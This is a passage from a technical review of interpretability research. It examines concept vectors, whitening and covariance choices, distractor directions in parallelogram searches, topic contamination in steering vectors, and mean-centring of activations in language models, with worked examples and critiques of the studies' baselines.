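For the second finding, Acharya and colleagues gave each model single words without surrounding text. For each concept, they computed a difference vector by subtracting the average activation for one side of the word pairs from the average for the other. They then measured how this vector's length was spread over the principal directions of the unembedding vectors.

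Both measures order these directions from highest variance to lowest and use the share of the vector's squared length along each. A Gini score compares those shares with the shares of the variance. It is zero if the two sets of shares match, positive if the vector's squared length is more concentrated in the high-variance directions than the variance is, and negative if it is less concentrated there. The spectral centre of mass is the vector's average position in this order, from 0 at the high-variance end to 1 at the low-variance end.

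Suppose there are four directions, with variances 4, 3, 2 and 1. A vector with a quarter of its squared length along each has a centre of mass of 0.5, the midpoint, but its Gini score is negative because the top direction has 40% of the variance and only 25% of the vector's squared length. A vector with shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in the same order, has a centre of mass of 0.67 and an even lower Gini score.

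Zero is the wrong baseline for the Gini score, because a random vector also scores below zero whenever the variances are unequal. The score was negative on average in all 17 models, and a test across models gave p = 4 × 10⁻⁹ against a true average of zero. But a random vector spreads its squared length almost evenly over the directions, whatever their variance. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top tenth of the directions holds 32% of the variance but only about 10% of a random vector's squared length. Random vectors should score even lower in Gemma models, where the top tenth holds 40–52% of the variance.

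The centre of mass doesn't have this problem, and the results on it are less uniform. Concept vectors lay further towards the low-variance end than random vectors of the same length in 13 of the 17 models:

| Models | Centre of mass, concept vectors minus random vectors |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | +0.205 to +0.286 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | +0.215 to +0.259 |
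| Llama 3.2 and OLMoE | little or none |

The gaps in the Qwen models are far too large to be chance, because the centre of mass of a random vector in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 0.01. The gaps also don't change consistently with model size. So concept vectors avoid the high-variance directions in the Qwen models and in most of the others, but this is not a general property of transformers.

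Random directions are also a lenient baseline. Activations vary more in some directions than others, and if they vary mostly along low-variance directions of the unembedding, the difference between *any* two words will lie there too. Differences between randomly paired words, as in the shuffling test for word vectors, would be a fairer baseline. If concept vectors lay in the low-variance directions more than these differences did, the concept would be the reason. With random directions as the only control, the result may be true of activations in general.

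### What the subtraction removes

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their result could be an artefact. Subtracting one word's activation from another's cancels whatever the two words share. If the shared part lies mostly along high-variance directions, the difference will lie mostly along low-variance ones, even if the model makes no special use of those directions.

Suppose the first coordinate separates nouns from verbs and varies a lot, and the second separates male from female and varies little. Then "king" could be (10, −1) and "queen" (10, 1). Their difference is (0, 2), which has no weight on the high-variance coordinate. This happens because researchers choose word pairs that differ in one respect and match in every other, so subtracting one word from the other cancels the features that vary most across words.

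By contrast, the difference between two unrelated words has the same spread as the words themselves, as the worked example showed. The artefact depends on how much the two words have in common, so it should be weaker for randomly paired words. This is another reason to use random pairs as a baseline.

Feeding in words by themselves adds a different risk, because a word with nothing before it carries the first token's massive activations. These vary only slightly between texts, but the variation is large compared with ordinary activation values, so subtraction can leave some of it behind. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that the signals responsible for attention sinks travel along the directions in which the embedding and unembedding matrices are weakest. Any leftover first-token signal would therefore lie in the low-variance directions, where Acharya and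 colleagues found their concept vectors. Placing the same words in the middle of ordinary sentences would test whether this signal explains their finding.

### Sparse autoencoder features and probes

To check that the result did not depend on subtraction, Acharya and colleagues extracted concept directions in two other ways. The first used published sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they took the features whose activity differed most between the two sides of its word pairs. Those features also scored below zero on the Gini measure.

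Some concepts shared a feature, so one unusual direction could have driven the result. But the feature shared by the most concepts, five of the 27, contributed least. The effect was stronger among the 18 concepts that didn't share a feature with any other.

This is the better of the two checks because the autoencoder learned its directions from ordinary text, not by subtracting word pairs. The word pairs only determine which features to examine. But a random vector also scores below zero, so the relevant comparison is with randomly chosen features of the same autoencoder. If all features lie towards the low-variance end, the result is a general property of autoencoder features and isn't specific to these concepts.

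The other check used linear probes, which classified words with over 99% accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Their weight vectors had average Gini scores of −0.167 and −0.185. The Llama result adds little, since the Llama 3.2 models were among those whose concept vectors showed little or no gap from random vectors.

Probes also don't escape the subtraction. Acharya and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If the probe's constant term is free of the penalty, as it usually is, the best weight vector has the form

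$$w = C\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i, \qquad \sum_i (y_i - p_i) = 0$$

where $x_i$ is the activation for word $i$, $y_i$ is its label (0 or 1), $p_i$ is the probability the probe assigns to label 1, and $C$ sets how weak the penalty is. Words with label 1 enter with positive coefficients and words with label 0 with negative ones, and the coefficients add up to zero. The probe is a weighted difference between the two groups, so anything all the words share cancels, just as it does in a difference of averages.

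The probes failed on Gemma-2-9B, with accuracy exactly at chance for 21 of 26 concepts and below 53% for all 26. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to their not centering the activations, combined with Gemma's normalization, which divides activations by their overall size without subtracting a mean. They left the model out of their claims about probes.

A mean offset should not change which probe is best, because a free constant term can absorb it, but it can make the best probe hard to find. The fitting procedure improves the weights in small steps, and a large shared offset makes those steps inefficient, so the procedure may stop before it has separated the classes. Alternatively, the inputs may have been so small that the penalty kept the weights close to zero. Centering and standardising the activations first would deal with both problems. A probe's chance-level accuracy may therefore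 reflect how a researcher prepared the data more than what the model represents.

### Unembedding vectors show the opposite pattern

Acharya and colleagues also built concept vectors directly from the unembedding matrix, by averaging differences such as $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$. These vectors had an average Gini score of about +0.07, so they aligned more with the high-variance directions than the low-variance ones. Differences between 1,000 random pairs of tokens had an average score of about −0.10. The gap was significant in all four models tested, small versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and SmolLM2.

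This test has a proper baseline, because random token pairs share whatever unevenness the unembedding vectors have. It also shows that subtraction doesn't always push a concept vector towards low variance. That weakens the artefact explanation but doesn't rule it out, because what activations have in common can differ from what unembedding vectors have in common.

The −0.10 for random pairs may come from using an uncentered covariance matrix. In the invented cloud, where the mean has squared length 4,000 and the total variance is 1,000, the direction of the mean accounts for about 80% of the uncentered matrix's total. Subtracting one token's vector from another cancels the mean, so the differences appear to avoid the leading direction. With a centered matrix, random pairs should score close to zero. Acharya and colleagues report that their main result survives centering, so the mean is unlikely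 to explain the activation-vector result, but it does shift the baseline for the scores.

They interpret the two patterns as a rotation, in which the model starts with concepts in high-variance directions and moves them into lower-variance ones as it processes the text. As evidence, they report that the average Gini score of the concept vectors falls across layers, from −0.009 at the embedding layer to −0.277 at the last.

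A simpler account comes from the theory they set out to test. In that theory, a concept's writing vector is the inverse covariance times its difference vector,

$$\lambda_W = \Sigma^{-1}\gamma_W$$

so each component of $\gamma_W$ along a principal direction gets divided by the variance there. Suppose the unembedding variances are 4 and 1, and $\gamma_W$ is (2, 1). It has 80% of its squared length along the high-variance direction. The writing vector is (0.5, 1), which has only 20% there. A concept whose unembedding vector favours the high-variance directions can thus have a writing vector that avoids them, without any rotation between layers.

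The match is only qualitative. Park and colleagues define the writing vector through pairs of contexts that change one concept in the *next* word, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The activation for the word "queen" in isolation instead reflects what is likely to follow "queen". A direct test would compare each activation vector with $\Sigma^{-1}\gamma_W$ and with the same product computed from randomised covariances.

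The language-transfer test may misapply the same formula. For two writing vectors, the causal inner product is $\lambda_W^\top\Sigma\lambda_Z$, which uses the covariance, not its inverse. Applying the inverse to vectors taken from activations would enlarge the directions that should shrink under the theory. If Whitened Causal Alignment does this, its failure to beat the fakes is even weaker evidence against the theory.

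### Steering and grammar

If high-variance directions carry mostly grammar, as Acharya and colleagues propose, pushing activations along those directions should damage the model's fluency more than pushing them along low-variance ones. To test this, they split each concept vector into the part in the top tenth of the principal directions and the part in the bottom tenth. They added each part at four layers in the second half of the network and measured the rise in perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. The test covered five models at six strengths, for 30 combinations.

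Strong pushes wrecked the models either way. Acharya and colleagues therefore kept only the 13 combinations in which neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. In seven of these the difference was significant, and each time the high-variance part did more damage. The clearest case for each model was:

| Model | Strength | Rise in perplexity, high-variance part | Rise, low-variance part |
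|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 5.6% | 5.1% (not significant) |

They acknowledge that they chose the 1,000% limit after seeing the results. They also did not correct for the number of tests. Above that limit, the pattern can reverse. In Qwen2.5-3B at strength 20, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 82%, while the low-variance part raised it by 197,000%.

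Even the consistent cases are weak evidence about grammar. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the last activation changes the score of each token by $\delta\cdot\gamma(y)$, and the variance of these changes over the vocabulary is $\delta^\top\Sigma\delta$. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top tenth of the directions holds 32% of the variance and the bottom tenth holds 2.1%. The score changes therefore have, on average, about 15 times as much variance when the added vector lies in the top tenth as when a vector of the same length lies in the bottom tenth. Adding a vector along high-variance directions should disrupt predictions more whatever those directions encode, though later layers can change the effect of a vector added earlier. The experiment also doesn't show whether the low-variance part steers the concept equally well, which Acharya and colleagues acknowledge.

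The other test looked for grammar directly. They trained classifiers to recognise a word's part of speech in English text from the last layer, using only the top or bottom tenth of the directions. Random subspaces of the same size served as a control:

| Model | Top tenth | Random tenth | Bottom tenth | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4% | 52.6% | 50.6% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8% | 58.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
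| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4% | 60.6% | 60.7% | 85.9% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.0% | 53.7% | 53.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7% | 55.5% | 57.6% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 57.4% | 58.6% | 81.3% |

The top tenth of directions by variance scored higher than the bottom tenth in six of eight models, by at most about five points, and lower in both Qwen 2.5 models. On Chinese text, the top tenth also scored lower in both models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. A random tenth of the directions usually came within three points of the top tenth. Grammar seems to be spread over most of the space, with a slight lean towards high-variance directions in English, so it doesn't seem to fill those directions and push concepts out.

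### High variance in which matrix?

No independent group seems to have repeated the measurement against the unembedding covariance. The closest studies use activation variance, which can disagree completely with the unembedding covariance. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions account for 90% of the activation variance in GPT-2's final layer and that removing the variation along them barely worsens prediction.

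Quemy also pushed GPT-2's final activations by 5% of their typical length and measured the change in the output distribution as a KL divergence. It was 0.12 nats for pushes along the eight directions with the most activation variance, 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the predictions are most sensitive. So directions with high activation variance disrupted GPT-2's output less than random ones did. Acharya and colleagues used the variance of the unembedding instead, and found that high-variance directions disrupt the output more than low-variance ones. GPT-2 is an extreme case, as activation variance is spread over many more directions in the final layers of Pythia-70m and the Qwen models Quemy tested.

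*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar separation in instruction-tuned models. At the final layer, the direction that favours the predicted token was 73 to 82 degrees from the main axes of activation variance. An unrelated direction would give similar angles, so this doesn't show that the model actively maintains the separation.

Activations vary considerably along concept vectors. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much tokens from 32 stories varied along about 1,000 directions per layer, and found more variation along 64 concept vectors than along random directions. The amount of variation depends on the data as well as the concept. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a direction separating true from false statements accounted for between 0.5% and 29% of the activation variance, depending on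 the task. Even 0.5% is a lot for one direction among thousands, although statements selected to be true or false will naturally vary in truth. This study also goes beyond word pairs, whereas Acharya and colleagues list their reliance on word pairs as a limitation.

A concept vector can therefore lie along low-variance directions of the unembedding and high-variance directions of the activations, so the cosine between two concept vectors after whitening can depend on which covariance is used. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 2) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6. If the unembedding variances are 4 and 1, whitening with them halves the first coordinate and raises the cosine to 0.88. If the activation variances are 1 and 4, whitening with them halves the second coordinate and makes the vectors orthogonal. A paper that reports a whitened cosine has to state which covariance it used and whether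 the vectors came from activations or from the unembedding.

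## Difference vectors and the directions that hide or imitate parallelograms

A direction along which activations vary a lot can make two difference vectors that express the same relation look less parallel, or make two unrelated ones look parallel. Li, Michaud and colleagues encountered the first problem when they searched for parallelograms in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, for *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025, first released in 2024).

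### A search that found mostly noise

The search generalised the king and queen analogy. Four vectors $a, b, c, d$ form a parallelogram if $b - a$ equals $d - c$, and a trapezoid if the two differences are parallel but have different lengths. The procedure doesn't need a list of relations:

1. Collect a set of vectors, either activations for words or the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder.
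2. Subtract every vector from every other one.
3. Sort the differences into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of averages. Scaling the differences to length 1 beforehand finds trapezoids, and keeping their lengths finds parallelograms.
4. Treat each cluster as a candidate relation, such as the step from a country to its capital.

Among autoencoder features, this search found mostly noise.

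A search this wide also needs a strict null. A set of 1,000 vectors has 499,500 differences, which form about 125 billion pairs. If the differences were independent random vectors, the highest cosine among these pairs would be about 0.2 with the variance spread equally over 1,000 directions, and above 0.8 with it spread equally over 39, the participation ratio of the stretched cloud in the worked example. Differences that share a word are also similar by construction, so some clusters may only group differences that start from the same word. A few good parallelograms from such a search would therefore be weak evidence of linear structure.

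To find out why the search had failed, Li and colleagues turned to the model's early layers, where many autoencoder features correspond to a single token. They used activations for word pairs with known relations from a published dataset. Even these pairs were usually far from forming parallelograms or trapezoids. In layer 0, the leading principal direction of the differences mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", and this distorts the shape the four words would otherwise form.

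Li and colleagues call such directions distractor features, and they are unrelated to the meaning of the text. Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels only what the two words share, so any difference in word length remains. Some of the distractors had no clear linguistic interpretation.

### Projecting out word length

To remove the distractors, they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labelled groups. In a small invented example with four word pairs and two relations, one coordinate of each difference is the change in the number of letters, and the other depends mostly on the relation.

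| Word pair | Relation | Change in length | Other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland → Bern | capital | −7 | 1.2 |
| Cuba → Havana | capital | 2 | 0.8 |
| Netherlands → Dutch | language | −6 | −1.2 |
| Egypt → Arabic | language | 1 | −0.8 |

The two capital differences have a cosine of −0.85, while Switzerland → Bern and Netherlands → Dutch have a cosine of 0.93. K-means would put the two steps that shorten the word in one cluster and the two that lengthen it in the other. Discriminant analysis changes this as follows:

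1. Average the differences within each relation. The averages are (−2.5, 1) for capitals and (−2.5, −1) for languages.
2. Measure the signal, which is the variance of these averages. It is 0 along the length coordinate and 1 along the other.
3. Measure the noise, which is the variance within each relation. It is 16.25 along the length coordinate and 0.04 along the other.
4. Keep the directions with the highest ratio of signal to noise. The ratio is 0 for length and 25 for the other coordinate, so the analysis keeps a direction almost identical to the latter.

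The projected differences are roughly 1.2 and 0.8 for capitals and −1.2 and −0.8 for languages, so k-means now groups them by relation. Li and colleagues report that the same operation made the clusters in Gemma-2-2b much tighter and the parallelograms and trapezoids much more accurate. The relations were easier to separate in the middle layers than in the early ones.

Discriminant analysis removes whatever varies within a relation and keeps whatever differs consistently between relations, so it doesn't always remove word length. Steps from a verb to its "-ing" form, such as "walk" to "walking" or "play" to "playing", add three letters. If the data included this relation, length would help to separate it from "capital of", and the analysis would keep the length direction. The "-ing" steps would then look parallel partly because they all lengthen the word by the same amount. The same direction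 can hide parallelism in "capital of", where the change in length varies from pair to pair.

### Could the projection create what it finds?

Discriminant analysis uses the relation labels, so it could produce tight clusters even where none exist. Gemma-2-2b's activations have more than 2,000 coordinates. If there are fewer differences than coordinates, we can almost always find directions in which every arbitrary group of differences collapses to a single point. With more differences the effect weakens, but it doesn't disappear. For two groups with random labels, the share of variance along the fitted direction that lies *between* the groups is, on average,

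$$\frac{p}{n-1}$$

where $p$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ is the number of differences. With 2,000 coordinates and 5,000 differences, this is 0.40, although the groups are meaningless.

Projecting to a few dimensions also increases the magnitude of cosines, even between random vectors. Discriminant analysis on $C$ relations finds at most $C - 1$ useful directions. The cosine between two random vectors in three dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.58, and in one dimension, as in the example, every cosine is 1 or −1.

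To see how much of the improvement is real, a researcher could fit the analysis on half of the word pairs, apply the same projection to the held-out half and measure how parallel the differences in that half are. They could also assign the relation labels at random, repeat the fit and compare how tight the clusters are. If random labels give clusters almost as tight as the real labels do, the clusters come from the fitting.

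Neither test controls for the gap between classes of words that Fournier and colleagues found in word vectors. To do that, a researcher has to shuffle the capitals among the countries before fitting. If the distractors are global directions, as Li and colleagues describe them, removing the ones found with some relations should also improve the parallelograms of relations left out of the fit.

Li and colleagues report none of these checks for the discriminant analysis, and it is unclear whether anyone else has run them. Li and colleagues did use similar controls for another result in the same paper, that autoencoder features active in the same passages also tend to point in similar directions. They shuffled the cluster labels and tested a classifier on held-out features.

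Cowley and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of water words and temperatures by not fitting anything. They ran the same test on analogies such as argument as war, where, for example, criticising corresponds to attacking. With shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.87 depending on the analogy, so even quite strong agreement could be due to chance. They attribute these high values to difference vectors that share a word.

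### When a dominant direction imitates additive structure

A dominant direction caused the opposite error in examples constructed by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They study models that turn images into vectors, using sets of images that combine concepts in a grid, such as every shape in every colour. A representation is additive if the vector for each image is a sum with one part per concept:

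$$z_{\text{colour, shape}} \approx u_{\text{colour}} + v_{\text{shape}}$$

In an exactly additive representation, the step from blue to red is the same for every shape, so the grid is made of parallelograms. Uselis and colleagues estimate the part for "red" by centering all the vectors and averaging those of the red images, and do the same for every other value. They then compute $R^2$, the share of total variance that the sums of these parts reproduce.

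Suppose four images have the following vectors:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| Blue | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

The first coordinate depends only on colour, but the second depends on the combination of colour and shape, so no sum of a colour part and a shape part can reproduce the second coordinate. The estimated parts are (10, 0) for red, (−10, 0) for blue and (0, 0) for both shapes. Their sums match the first coordinate exactly and are off by 1 in the second for all four points, yet $R^2$ is 1 − 1/101, or 0.99. The blue-to-red steps are (20, 2) for squares and (20, −2) for circles. The cosine between them is 0.98, so the four points look like a nearly perfect parallelogram.

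Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10. The two steps become (2, 2) and (2, −2), which are orthogonal, and $R^2$ falls to 0.5. This is because $R^2$ weights each direction by its variance, and whitening makes those variances equal. $R^2$ is then the plain average of 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second.

The examples in the paper behave the same way. In one, noise is smaller than the contribution of the first concept but distorts the rest of the representation, and $R^2$ falls from 0.813 to 0.509 after whitening. In another, the vectors contain no information about the second concept, and $R^2$ falls from 0.991 to 0.564. An exactly additive representation keeps an $R^2$ of 1, because any linear change of coordinates turns parallelograms into parallelograms.

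Uselis and colleagues therefore whiten before scoring real models. On three image datasets, models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families had a whitened $R^2$ of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Each model beat its baseline, but the representations are only partly additive. Before scoring, the researchers fit a linear probe for each concept value and keep only the part of each vector that the probes use. This step uses the labels, as discriminant analysis does, and could favour directions that look additive, so the baseline is essential.

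A low whitened score is also ambiguous, because whitening amplifies noise. Restricting the vectors to the directions the probes use reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Perfect probes don't guarantee additivity either. Uselis and colleagues constructed representations in which linear classifiers label every combination correctly even though $R^2$ is as low as 0.32.

The researchers trained probes on 10% of the concept combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. Models with a higher whitened $R^2$ had higher probe accuracy, and a network with random weights scored low on both measures.

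The same untrained network serves as a control for the parallel steps. In trained models, the average similarity was 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for the same concept and 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different concepts. In the untrained network, similarity was also higher within concepts than across them, but the similarity across concepts was 0.32. So some of the parallelism exists before training, and the clearer effect of training is to separate the concepts.

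### A planted topic in a concept vector

Distractors can also enter a concept vector through the choice of texts. The usual concept vector is a difference of means, which cancels a topic only if the topic is equally common in texts with and without the concept.

Suppose 90% of the texts with the concept are about cooking, compared with 20% of the others. The difference vector then includes 0.7 times the shift between cooking texts and other texts. If the cooking shift is 2.3 times as long as the concept's own shift and at right angles to it, the difference vector has a cosine of 0.85 with the cooking direction.

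In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) planted a topic in this way. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, which means adding a concept vector to a model's activations while it writes. They sorted the benchmark's instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. A language model then rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English, and the researchers combined the three ratings into one score.

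They tested a variant of the difference of means, which subtracts the average over all the classes from the average for the target class. The vector trained on the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, so that direction accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length. Its steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the vector from the balanced set. Removing the topic direction from the skewed vector raised its score to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the topic caused the lower score.

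The change in steering score is a cleaner measure of the skew's effect than the cosine of 0.849, because a vector from balanced data may already lean towards the topic. Topics are a major source of variation between texts, so many vectors will overlap somewhat with a topic direction.

A shared topic can therefore make unrelated concepts look geometrically related. If two concept vectors each have a cosine of 0.849 with the same topic direction and their remaining parts are orthogonal, the cosine between them is 0.72, even if the concepts are unrelated.

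Xenos and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't need topic labels. It scores each direction by how far the target class's activations spread from the overall average, minus how far the other classes' activations do. A direction with a spread of 4 for the target and 1 for the others scores 3, while one with spreads of 9 and 10 scores −1. The method then projects the concept vector onto the highest-scoring directions. The score can also weight the other classes' spread more or less heavily.

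On the skewed set, this correction lowered the cosine with the topic to 0.071 and gave a steering score of 0.543, 88% of what the same method scored on balanced data. The correction uses concept labels, but the test uses newly generated text, so a projection that fitted noise would be unlikely to improve the score. The steering score is therefore stronger evidence than a tighter cluster in the data used for fitting.

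The projection also improved ordinary difference-of-means vectors on the full benchmark, by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three models. This suggests that normal training sets contain distractors too, although part of the gain may come from tuning the projection separately for each concept. A distractor that appears only in the target's texts would remain after the projection, because nothing in the other classes marks it as unrelated to the concept, so only better data can separate it from the concept.

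### Agreement between differences and steering

Parallel difference vectors are sometimes informative about a model's behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether the degree to which individual difference vectors agree in direction predicts how well their average works as a steering vector. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

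Braun ran the model on each of 250 training questions twice, once followed by the answer that matches the behaviour and once followed by the other answer. Each difference vector is the difference between the two activations at the answer token in layer 13 of 32, and the steering vector is the average of all 250. Braun measured agreement as the mean cosine between the difference vectors and the steering vector. On 500 separate questions, Braun then measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the matching answer, and the fraction of questions on which it shifted the preference the wrong way.

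Steering worked more reliably on datasets whose differences agreed more, and on those where the activations for matching and non-matching answers were better separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Difference vectors typically have a higher cosine with their average than with each other. If 250 differences have an average pairwise cosine of 0.25, each has a cosine of about 0.5 with their mean. Unrelated differences would have a cosine of only about 0.06 with their mean, but this chance level would be higher if all the differences shared a distractor.

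The answer token is an obvious candidate in these datasets. The two activations in each pair follow different answers, either "A" and "B" or "Yes" and "No", so every difference includes the step between the two tokens. Suppose the behaviour contributes (1, 0) and the step from "A" to "B" contributes (0, 2). If the matching answer is "B" half the time, half the differences are (1, 2) and the other half are (1, −2). The cosine between these two vectors is −0.6, even though the behaviour contributes the same amount to both. The letter's contribution cancels in the average, so the steering vector is still correct, but the differences appear to agree poorly.

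If the matching answer were always "B", every difference would be (1, 2) and the agreement would be perfect. Steering along that vector would also push the model towards "B", so it would seem to work on any test with the same imbalance. A test with the answers swapped would show whether the letter explained both results.

Braun's result comes from one model and one layer. It compares datasets instead of varying agreement within one, so a behaviour that the model represents strongly could produce both high agreement and reliable steering. Even so, the result links the parallelism of difference vectors to an effect on held-out questions, unlike the clusters in Gemma-2-2b.

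The converse does not hold, because vectors that steer equally well need not be parallel. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, and when one kind worked well on a dataset, the others tended to as well.

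## Where is zero? Steering vectors and the choice of origin

A steering vector built by subtracting one group of texts' activations from another's does not depend on where zero is, because any shift of the origin cancels. But many concepts have no natural opposite to subtract. A researcher with a few hundred fantasy stories and nothing to contrast them with has to measure "fantasy" from some starting point, and the simplest is zero. That works badly because activations share a large offset from zero.

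### How far activations lie from zero

Adler and colleagues measured the offset at every layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B. For each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they averaged the activations over all its occurrences in web text, then averaged the resulting 1,000 vectors. The length of this final average grew from 35 after GPT-2's first layer to 379 after its last, and from 25 at Gemma-2's input to 424 after its last layer.

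The table shows some of the layers. The third column is the mean distance between a token's own average and the overall average. The last column is $m/(m+t)$, calculated from these figures, which is the approximate cosine to expect between the averages of two unrelated tokens.

| Model and layer | Length of the overall average | Mean distance from it | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, input | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.44 |
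| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, input | 25.5 | 78.3 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2, layer 5 | 47.0 | 56.1 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2, layer 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.70 |

The average's length by itself exaggerates the change, because the whole cloud grows as layers add to it. In Gemma-2, the average becomes more than four times as long between layers 13 and 26, but the expected cosine hardly changes. In GPT-2, however, the average grows faster than the cloud's spread in the last two layers, and the expected cosine rises from about 0.7 to 0.9. Single activations scatter around their token's average, so cosines between them should be somewhat lower than these values.

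### Subtracting a general average

The offset is a problem for anyone who uses an average activation as a steering vector. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe an activation from a set of target texts as a sum of three parts:

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

Here $f$ is the direction of the behaviour the texts share, $\alpha_i$ is its strength, $b$ is an offset common to all activations, and $v_i$ is everything else. If the $v_i$ average to zero, the mean over many target texts approaches $\alpha f + b$. The mean over general texts approaches $b$, so subtracting it from the target mean leaves $\alpha f$.

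Suppose $b$ is (10, 0, 0), fantasy adds (0, 2, 0) and science fiction adds (0, 0, 2). The two genre averages are then (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), and their cosine is 0.96. Subtracting $b$ from both averages reduces the cosine to 0.

The procedure, which they call mean-centring, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the target texts and average the activations of all tokens at one layer.
2. Do the same for a sample of general text. They used 200 short documents from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.
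3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. While the model writes, add the result, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activation of the final token at one layer.

To see what the vectors encode, Jorgensen and colleagues ranked all tokens by their dot product with each genre's vector in layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. Without the subtraction, the top five tokens were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports, and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With the subtraction, the top five included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

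They then cut stories from each genre in half and had GPT-2 small continue them while steering it towards another genre. The target genre's characteristic words became more frequent, and the original genre's became less frequent.

In another test, GPT-2 small continued 95 toxic comments while steered by the average activation on 500 short loving texts. Two classifiers rated the centered vector's text as more positive and less toxic than the uncentered vector's. The centered vector also did better than the "Love" activation minus the "Hate" activation. A centered vector made from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive. Jorgensen and colleagues tuned the steering strengths to minimise toxicity and did not measure fluency, and many of the continuations they print are repetitive or disjointed.

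The clearest numbers come from vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming the capital of a country. These are averages over prompts that demonstrate the task. In layer 15 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, mean-centring raised the average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, tested it on the same model and reported the best result over all layers and strengths:

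| Task | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% |
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% |

Mean-centring clearly helps, but it is less clear that this is because it removes the offset. It did not improve accuracy in every layer of GPT-J. Jorgensen and colleagues expected the largest gains where the average cosine between activations was highest, but they found no such link across layers.

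### The general average is a second group of texts

Mean-centring does not change the difference between two group means, because the subtracted mean cancels. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that methods based on contrasting pairs may centre implicitly for this reason. A mean-centred vector is itself a difference of means, with general text as the second group, so it has the same weaknesses as other difference-of-means concept vectors.

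The fantasy vector, for example, comes from comparing short stories written by GPT-3.5 with web documents. The two sets differ in genre, author and whether the text tells a story. The other genre vectors also contain these differences, which can make the vectors look alike, just as a shared topic can. In layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, "Celestial" and "Primordial" are among the top tokens for both fantasy and science fiction even after centering, although the two genres may really share that vocabulary. Subtracting the average of the genre vectors from each one would remove the shared part, but it would create other problems.

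The vector can also reflect text length, as it did for the invented happy and sad texts. This can happen if the target texts and the general texts differ in length and the averages include the first token's massive activations.

### A direction, or a direction and a starting point

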